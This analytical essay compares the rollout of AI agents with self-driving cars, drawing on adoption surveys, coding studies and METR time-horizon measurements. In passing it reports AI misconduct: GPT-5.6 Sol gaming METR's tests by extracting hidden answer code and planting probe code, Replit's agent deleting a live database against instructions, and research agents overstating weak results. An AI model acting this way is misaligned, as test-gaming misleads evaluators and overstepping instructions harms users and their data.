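A forecaster who expects steady additions from something that grows in proportion to its size will predict too much at first and too little later. Suppose a taxi service provides 10,000 rides a week and doubles every year, but the forecaster expects it to add 100,000 weekly rides each year. After three years, she expects 310,000 rides a week and it provides 80,000. After six years, her forecast is about right. After eight, she expects 810,000 and it provides more than 2.5 million.

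The record of self-driving cars fits the first half of the law. It's too early to test the second half, because robotaxis have had so little effect. Underwood's panel and Brooks both underestimated how soon the first robotaxis would arrive, but the law is about effects, not arrival dates. Christensen's forecast that children born in 2017 would never drive was about an effect, but it was probably too optimistic.

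Amara also didn't say how long the short run is, so almost any successful technology can be made to fit. Fusion power has disappointed people for 70 years, but nobody cites it as an example of the law. The law is a fair warning against concluding from missed dates that a technology will never matter, but it can't be used to predict when the technology will matter.

### Firms and their agents

The best recent evidence on whether firms are past the product stage comes from the consultancy McKinsey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey that ran from 4 May to 8 June. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations, and 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. A random sample would contain far fewer large firms, and McKinsey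 sells advice on adopting AI.

Among the large organisations, 40% of respondents said they were scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller ones, the share stayed at 22%. No more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, such as IT or marketing, and only 3% did in manufacturing.

Reported effects on profit changed less. The share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit was 37%, about the same as in 2025. That flat share could hide bigger gains at firms where AI was already contributing, but the share reporting a large contribution, at least 5% of profit along with "significant" value, was also flat, at about 6%. Meanwhile, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

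This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, and one result resembles what happened when factories electrified. Nearly three quarters of the respondents with large gains said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. Only 92 respondents had large gains, though, and a firm that is doing well may find it easier to reorganise.

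People who use AI have also expected its effects too soon. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026, 14% said it had. Even so, 39% now expect cuts in the coming year. Few of the respondents were selling AI, so salesmanship can't fully explain why forecasts of its effects are too early.

### More code, few more releases

Agents are furthest along in programming, so the effects of wide use should appear there first. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who now appear not to use AI use it privately. They also ran the same test on coding tools without AI, to check that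 the method wasn't just picking up busy periods.

The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

| What they counted | After adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
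| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking numbers by the human work that remains at each step, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions. A one-step illustration shows how strict 0.25 is. If code and human effort matter equally, and x is the amount of code compared with before, then

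output = ((x⁻³ + 1)/2)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but unlimited code raises it by only 26% if people do no more reviewing than before. Better agents could raise output by more than that only by also taking over some of the human steps.

Releasing more software doesn't mean people use more of it, either. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had increased since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them.

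The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. Software built this way would not appear in an app store, so the true effect on useful software is probably larger than 30%.

### Growth that robotaxis never had

People have taken up AI much faster than robotaxis. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Anthropic (2025) reported that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and that the internet had taken about five years to get that far. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but organisations are also paying for AI. In McKinsey's survey, 28% of respondents said their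 organisation spent more than a tenth of its technology budget on AI, and 60% expected spending on it to rise.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that having access to AI is not the same as using it. Many of ChatGPT's first 100 million users tried it out of curiosity, and it took about another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

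That is a good answer to the user counts. But even 0.5% of work hours, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, is about 50 times the share of trips that robotaxis have reached after six years. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's lead, because an hour of work with a chatbot's help is more like an hour of driver assistance than a robotaxi ride. Still, anyone who expects agents to spread at the pace of robotaxis has to explain why agents started so much faster.

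A more fundamental reply is that agents might do the adapting. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, but a sufficiently capable agent might learn a firm's habits on the job and solve problems with its own deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the system, in law, liability and institutions. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that the effects may come gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

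AI developers can also use their own agents to write code and run experiments. Because they are then the inventor, producer and customer, they don't have to wait for other companies to adopt the technology, and they need no regulator's permit to start. The GitHub results suggest that human bottlenecks would slow them too, but public releases are a poor measure of research, where one successful experiment can matter more than a hundred finished apps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in its own development to grow gradually. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems start improving themselves.

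### Claims the argument doesn't reach

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Their argument therefore gives no reason to change forecasts of what agents will be able to do by a given date. That includes Amodei's forecast, if it is only about ability, and any extension of METR's time horizons. Predictions that mass unemployment or a jump in growth will follow a year or two after agents gain those abilities are about the last two stages, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument should move those predictions to later dates.

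This case is harder to test than it should be. When forecasters asked the pair what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. They gave no measure or probability, so nobody can score their forecast, just as nobody can score the one from the professor in Port Ellery.

The argument also barely applies to harm that needs only a few users. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise mainly when people deploy it, but they accept that even an obscure deployer might cause a catastrophe by losing control of a system. A criminal can also use an AI agent to break into computers without waiting for firms to reorganise their work.

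## How much failure the work of AI agents can tolerate

The first disagreement between the sceptics and their critics is about how reliable agents need to be. Sceptics expect that agents will have to become about as reliable as drivers before they can work unsupervised, while Christiano thinks mistakes are more tolerable in most jobs than in driving. Measuring both kinds of work in hours between failures makes them easier to compare.

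### Drivers and agents on one scale

Crash rates are reported per mile, so converting them to hours requires an average speed. The table below uses 25 miles an hour, as Kalra and Paddock did for their imaginary test fleet. The first two rows cover human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates and come from Waymo's own comparison.

The agent considered here is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If an agent fails at a steady rate, the average time between failures is 1.44 times its 50% horizon, or 4.5 times its 80% horizon.

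| Who fails, and how | Hours between failures |
|---|---|
| Drivers in Waymo's areas: a crash that injures someone | 10,600 |
| Drivers in Waymo's areas: a crash that seriously injures or kills someone | 187,000 |
| All American drivers in 2013: a death | 3.7 million |
| Opus 4.5: a failed task, judging by its 50% horizon | 7 |
| Opus 4.5: a failed task, judging by its 80% horizon | 2 |
| People who tried METR's tasks: a failed task | 2 |

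Judging by its 50% horizon, Opus 4.5 would have to fail 1,500 times less often to match the rate at which drivers injure someone. Newer models have longer horizons, but a 1,500-fold increase would take more than ten doublings.

The comparison is rough. The assumed driving speed matters least, since doubling it only halves the drivers' hours. The agents' hours are the time the work would take a human. Agents usually finish it much faster, so they fail more often per hour of running time than the table suggests. Crash statistics also leave out drivers who miss a turning or give up on a parking space, but an agent fails a METR task whenever its work doesn't pass the scoring, even if it has harmed nobody. Many of METR's tasks are also harder than most driving.

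The last row is the best reason not to read the table as a ranking of people and machines. It comes from Toby Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, where a METR graph shows people succeeding about half the time on tasks that take an hour and a half. People who fail at a software task every couple of hours can drive for years without hurting anyone. Much of the gap between drivers and agents therefore comes from the difficulty of the tasks and what counts as a failure.

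### Ord's half-life

Ord, who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, asked why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a sixteen-hour one, which could be just two eight-hour tasks in a row. He suggested that the agent has some chance of failing in each minute of the work, counted in human time, and that this chance stays the same throughout. An agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work then has one chance in four of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. For a task of length t,

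chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord called h the agent's half-life. A long chain of steps would produce this pattern if every step had to succeed and the agent rarely recovered from a mistake.

Turning the formula round gives the longest task that an agent completes at a success rate p:

horizon at p = h × log₂(1/p)

If an agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, its 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon 0.15 times, and its 99% horizon 0.0145 times. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Opus 4.5 has a half-life of 289 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is about 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes.

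Other models missed in the same direction. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, when a constant failure rate predicts about three times. Ord first thought the difference small enough to be noise. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind after another researcher fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

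chance of success = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is Ord's original. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6. For people the estimate was 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

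Even the Weibull curve doesn't fully account for Opus 4.5's results. With k at 0.6, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes, still well above the estimated 27. Ord had expected the model to have a lower k, closer to the human figure, and was puzzled when the estimate was similar to those of other agents, which he suspected was due to noise.

### What 99% would imply

METR read its 27 minutes from a fitted log-logistic curve rather than counting it directly. All three curves can be extended to 99%, starting from the same 50% horizon.

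| Curve for Opus 4.5 | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| METR's log-logistic curve | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |

None of the figures in the last column is reliable. METR said in 2025 that it had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at 95%. The researcher whose analysis changed Ord's mind found that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fitted the data about equally well. Ord pointed out that the two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon could still differ by a factor of 20, and he called such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR (2026) later enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, which helps most with long tasks, since the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Measuring a 1% failure rate would require many more short tasks.

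Ord calculated that if agents fail at a constant rate and the length of task they can do doubles every seven months, they will complete tasks of any given length 99% of the time about four years after they complete them half the time. If the true curve of success rate against task length is flatter, as METR's data suggest, the wait is longer. A forecaster who expects agents to do a month's work unsupervised soon after they can do it half the time is assuming a much steeper curve than anyone has found.

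### Bad luck and impossible tasks

A falling failure rate could explain the short 80% horizon, but so could variation among METR's tasks, with some short ones nearly impossible for a given model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the two explanations can produce exactly the same curve. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the curve could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, high for some and low for others. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

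Repeating a task can show whether an agent failed by chance. If it did, a second attempt will often end differently from the first, but on METR's tasks it usually doesn't. Zhao cites an analysis in which all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

Zhao also used the repeated attempts to test whether the failure rate falls during a task, and found no evidence that it does. For the five best models in METR's older set of tasks, the rate seemed to rise, as it would if errors compounded. That rise is a fragile result, because in the newer set it held for only three of the five leading models that had suitable repeat runs. In a related test, it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The paper is a preprint with one author, who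 used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code and then checked their work personally. The claim that the curve can't distinguish the two explanations is safer, because it follows from long-established results in statistics.

Retrying helps more when an agent fails by chance than when it fails the same task every time. If an agent fails half the time by chance, three attempts give it an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours, so more attempts could have raised the share it completed to about two thirds, but probably no higher.

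### Undoing and checking

Retries help most when a person can cut a job into pieces, test each one and throw away the failures. Suppose an agent with Opus 4.5's half-life takes on a job that would take a person 24 hours, or three working days, and fails at Ord's constant rate. It has about a 3% chance of finishing the whole job without failing, so it needs 32 attempts on average, or roughly 760 hours' worth of human work. If it does the job in one-hour pieces and repeats only those that fail, it needs about 28 hours' worth. This assumes that the tests catch every failure, that the agent fails a piece only through bad luck, and that it can undo its steps. Replit's AI coding assistant broke the last condition in 2025, when it deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to.

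Checking also takes human time, and a simple rule gives the limit. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability s, and checking its work takes v hours. Someone who tries the agent first spends v hours checking and then, if it has failed, T hours doing the job. This saves time on average when

v < s × T

Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, so it saves time on those tasks if checking its work takes less than about 2 hours 24 minutes. An agent that fails half the time can therefore be very useful. A driver who supervises a partly automated car has to watch the road for the whole trip, so checking takes as long as driving. The software saves no time until the driver can stop watching, however good it is. The time needed for checking is probably the biggest practical difference between driving and office work.

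### When code outruns its reviewers

If people have to check everything, their time limits how much work gets done. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a one-year target of doubling the number of code changes each engineer merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of changes as written by AI.

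| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes rose by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment. On these figures, the number of changes that someone commented on still rose by about two thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

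The quality measures available to He and colleagues didn't get worse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, or the damage may not have appeared yet, since these measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The study supports the first explanation over months but provides little evidence about years. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, because it had many new projects and no limit on AI spending.

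### Research that passes no test

Unlike code, much work doesn't come with tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to a conference but not yet published. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, extra computing for experiments and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

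The agents did all the engineering without help, and the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

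Checking helps only if the next attempt is better, and these agents' main problem was that they couldn't improve their drafts. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and these reviewers never accepted one. The reviewers made many of the criticisms that the human authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own answers to compare it with. But the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to explain them. The work tolerates failure well, because an agent's bad research paper does little damage beyond the days an expert spends reading it, yet the agents still couldn't do it. Tolerance for failure doesn't make an agent capable, but it does remove one reason for a long delay after the agent becomes capable.

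### Consistency

A user who knows which tasks an agent will fail can avoid giving it those tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how predictable agents are, separately from how often they succeed. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were.

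Over those two years, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the assistant tasks. Most models coped with broken tools, but many had trouble when the same request was worded differently. Newer models were better at matching their stated confidence to their success rate, but not consistently better at telling which tasks they had got wrong, which users need to know to decide what to check.

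The poor result is partly due to how consistency is defined. An agent that succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)². If it goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time, it becomes more useful, but its score falls from a perfect 1 to 0. The finding is therefore compatible with fast progress in what agents can do, and is a problem mainly for people who want to stop checking agents' work.

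The group, which includes Narayanan, makes the same distinction between two uses of agents. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, because a person approves its work, but it is unacceptable when its output takes effect without review.

### Where driving's demands apply

As a rough rule, an agent can be left to work unsupervised if its chance of a harmful failure is smaller than the hours it saves divided by the hours lost to a failure. If a task saves five hours and a mistake takes ten to fix, the agent can fail almost half the time. If a mistake takes 5,000 hours to fix, it has to fail less than once in 1,000 tasks. The rule counts only the user's losses, but some agent errors harm other people, as in the 2026 incidents in which agents acted on outside organisations' systems.

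The demands of driving apply most strongly to work that nobody can check before it takes effect and nobody can undo.

| Kind of work | Can someone check it first? | Can someone undo it? | Do driving's demands apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and personal tools | Yes, but it's seldom worth it | Yes | No |
| Company software with tests, review and gradual release | Yes, while reviewers keep up | Usually | Mostly not |
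| Research and advice | Yes, but it takes an expert's time | Until someone acts on it | Mostly not |
| Customer service with power to refund or cancel | Rarely | Often, at a cost | Partly |
| Changes to live databases, payments and security settings | Only if the agent has to wait | Often not | Yes |
| Machinery near people | No | No | Yes |

Some of this work can tolerate less failure than driving can. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

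Most jobs combine several of these rows. A software engineer may spend most of the week on code that tests and colleagues will check, and an hour changing a live system, where a mistake could lose customers' data. An agent could take over most of that engineer's hours well before it could replace the engineer. Christiano's argument is right about most of the work, but the sceptics are right about the hour spent on the live system. How long an unsupervised replacement takes depends on whether a company can separate the risky work from the rest, for example by giving the agent a copy of the database and requiring a person to approve changes to the real one. Like a robotaxi's operating area, such limits let the agent work alone sooner by keeping it away from situations it can't yet handle.

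Work can also become less tolerant of failure. At the company that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of code changes no longer had a human reviewer by April 2026. Where automated checks are weak, a company that drops human review needs agents whose reliability is closer to a driver's, whether or not it has measured how often they fail.

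## Whether measured trends forecast better than promises did

California made companies publish measurements of their self-driving cars every year, and one company gave its own as the reason to believe its launch date. This undermines the argument, made by some people who expect capable AI agents soon, that the comparison with cars fails because carmakers only made promises, whereas forecasts about agents extend a measured trend.

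### Miles between disengagements

A disengagement happens when a human takes over from the driving software during testing, or the software hands over control. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies with test permits to report each year how far their cars had driven themselves on the state's public roads and how many disengagements there had been. Dividing the distance by the number of disengagements gives the average distance between them.

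Google's cars improved quickly at first. Waymo (2017) reported 0.8 disengagements per thousand miles for 2015 and 0.2 for 2016, so the average distance between disengagements rose from 1,250 miles to about 5,100. Waymo (2019) reported an average of 5,595 miles for 2017 and 11,017 for 2018.

WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* (2017) compared these figures with an estimate that American drivers crash once every 165,000 miles, or about once every 80,000 miles if unreported crashes are included. It calculated that Waymo would reach one disengagement every 330,000 miles if it improved fourfold each year for three more years, but called this forecast highly speculative.

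The date on which Waymo's trend reaches 165,000 miles depends heavily on the years chosen to fit it.

| Years used | Doubling time | Trend reaches 165,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2016 | 6 months | Spring 2019 |
| 2016 to 2017 | 8 years | 2056 |
| 2015 to 2017 | 11 months | Mid-2022 |
| 2015 to 2018 | 11 to 12 months | Summer 2022 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 22 months | End of 2025 |

A forecaster who had only the first two reports, in February 2017, would have expected human-level driving in a little over two years. Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public after 3.7 years, which gives a lateness ratio of about 1.6, the same as Brin's and lower than GM's or Tesla's. The ratio would be more than two if measured against Cruise's commercial service in San Francisco, which began in 2022.

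Someone who waited for the 2018 figures and used all four years would have forecast summer 2022. That forecast was good in one respect, since the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety later found that Waymo's cars had far fewer reportable crashes than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. But someone in early 2018 who used only the latest change, a 9% improvement from 2016 to 2017, would have forecast 2056. Waymo had 63 disengagements in California in 2017, so the margin of error on that year's rate was about 25% either way, and the true change could have been anything from a stall to a large gain.

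Cruise had a much steeper trend. Between June 2015 and September 2016, its rate fell from over 500 disengagements per thousand miles to under three, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. The distance between disengagements was doubling every two months, and if that had continued, Cruise would have matched human drivers in the spring of 2018. But in the 2017 reporting year it averaged 1,214 miles between disengagements. Early improvements are a poor guide to later ones because a car that needs help every two miles has faults that engineers can find quickly.

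Even so, Cruise said in January 2018 that its "rapid rate of improvement" was why it was confident of launching in 2019, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Need Humans Less and Less, California Data Shows*. GM's promise therefore rested on a measured trend, but it was still two to three years too early.

### Why the distances misled

The DMV counted a disengagement when the system detected a failure or when safety required the test driver to take over at once. It chose this definition so that companies would not have to report routine handovers, but it let each company decide which interventions safety had required. WonderHowTo's industry source said his company replayed disengagements in simulation and found that the car would not have crashed in many of them. Test drivers also take over early, as they should, so a careful company could look worse than a careless one.

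Companies also chose where to drive. Waymo's cars covered about 2 million miles in 25 cities in 2017, according to a news report quoted on a Tesla owners' forum in *The competitive landscape of autonomous car companies*. Only 352,545 of those miles were in California, down from 635,868 the year before. If Waymo had moved its easier or harder driving out of the state, its California disengagement rate would have changed even if its software had not. Honda and Volkswagen reported no autonomous miles in California for 2016. BMW had the second-best rate that year, with one disengagement in 638 miles.

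Disengagement counts also don't track crash counts. The Robot Report listed 105 disengagements and 22 minor crashes for Cruise in 127,516 miles in 2017, with safety drivers in the cars. Crashes can happen without a disengagement when someone else hits the test car, and cautious test drivers add disengagements that involve no crash.

Waymo's current service shows how widely such measures can differ. Its cars in California stop for remote assistance about once every 206 miles, yet they are in less than a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers. A remote assistance stop isn't the same as a disengagement, but both count the moments when software needs a person. By a standard of 165,000 miles between requests for help, the cars still wouldn't count as safe. Brooks also expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless cars succeed, but because it determines whether they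 make money.

The reports would also have stopped being informative at about the level of reliability that mattered, with too few disengagements to measure progress. A car that disengaged once every 165,000 miles would have done so twice in all of Waymo's California driving in 2017 and seven times in 2018.

### How METR draws its line

METR's time horizon is a better-designed measure. A computer can score every task. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate if nobody finished. The curve that METR fits to a model's results is

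chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). METR fits h and β separately for each model and gives less weight to tasks that belong to large families of similar tasks.

METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the larger set of tasks METR introduced in January 2026, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards (165 days on the old set) and every 89 days from 2024 onwards. An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

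METR's trend is much stronger evidence than Waymo's four annual figures. It covers models from several developers over more than six years, and progress sped up, whereas Waymo's slowed after its first year. The choice of years still affects the forecast, but less than for Waymo, where it moved the date by 37 years. Going from 16-hour tasks to month-long tasks (167 working hours) requires 3.4 doublings, which would take about ten months at the fastest of METR's rates and two years at the slowest.

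Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so a doubling time fitted to those years makes progress look faster than it was. Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to METR's assumption, so extrapolations from here should be more reliable.

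METR (2026) also tested how much a single time horizon estimate depends on METR's own choices. Most of the tests used Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, improving the model's results lowers its score, because a few failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task. Human times are also noisy, with about 80% of individual attempts falling within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might cut the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no cut to 60%. METR considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of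 uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

These errors affect a forecast less than their size suggests. If horizons double every four months, a model whose true horizon is half the published one is only four months behind the trend line. An error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope.

### Beyond 16 hours

Like the disengagement reports, METR's measure has run short of data at the high end. Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours" in the spring of 2026, and METR now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder. Adding more is expensive because METR has to write the tasks and pay people to spend several days on each.

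The next problem was cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it planted code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR (2026) reported three results.

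| How METR treats the cheating | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, so on a trend that doubles every four months, the choice of how to count cheating moves the model by a year and a half. Counting cheating as failure is sensible, because a customer who asks for working software doesn't want a program that copies the expected answers. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so the lowest figure could well be too low.

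METR's latest update came out on 20 November 2026. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks far longer than the old ones, and others that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

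A computer could check all of METR's original tasks, and Karpathy saw the fastest progress on that kind of work. The original trend line may therefore overstate how fast agents are improving in general. Self-driving test miles had a similar bias when a company tested its cars where they drove best.

### Who measures

Waymo and Cruise counted their own disengagements. METR measures other organisations' models and has kept about 85% of its tasks private, so a company can't easily train a model to pass them. Once a model is public, METR can test it without the developer's approval.

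METR is less independent when it needs something only the developer has. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days before its release, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary (METR, 2026).

In the most important case so far, the trend itself may be speeding up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about that estimate. It also warned that the index it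 used covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real gains, and that progress before 2025 may have been unusually slow.

If that is right, someone who extends the old line will expect capable agents later than they arrive. But outsiders can't verify the claim, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) were already asking whether a group that depends on a company's cooperation can act as a check on it. Waymo's early reports were less independent but easier to verify, since the state published the miles and the disengagements and anyone could calculate the rate.

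### From the benchmark to the office

Test cars drove on real roads, but METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work, which usually involves other people, earlier conversations and goals that a program can't score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) describes this on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software. The software's maintainers rejected half of the fixes that had passed, because the code was poor or broke conventions.

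AI companies have started to publish results from their own work, which are the best evidence on the size of the gap between benchmarks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses these results to estimate the length of real tasks that AI agents complete 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

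The 33-fold gap partly reflects other people's extrapolations. Naam's benchmark figures come from a rule of thumb, not METR measurements. The rule converts scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into time horizons beyond the range that METR can test. METR's own 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is about four hours, 15 times the OpenAI figure. Some gap was also to be expected, because METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take people new to a project, and an expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster.

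A constant gap would only delay the forecast. Even a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026.

OpenAI's own summary seems to point the other way. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that from March to October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's curve can convert these rates into time horizons if we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks.

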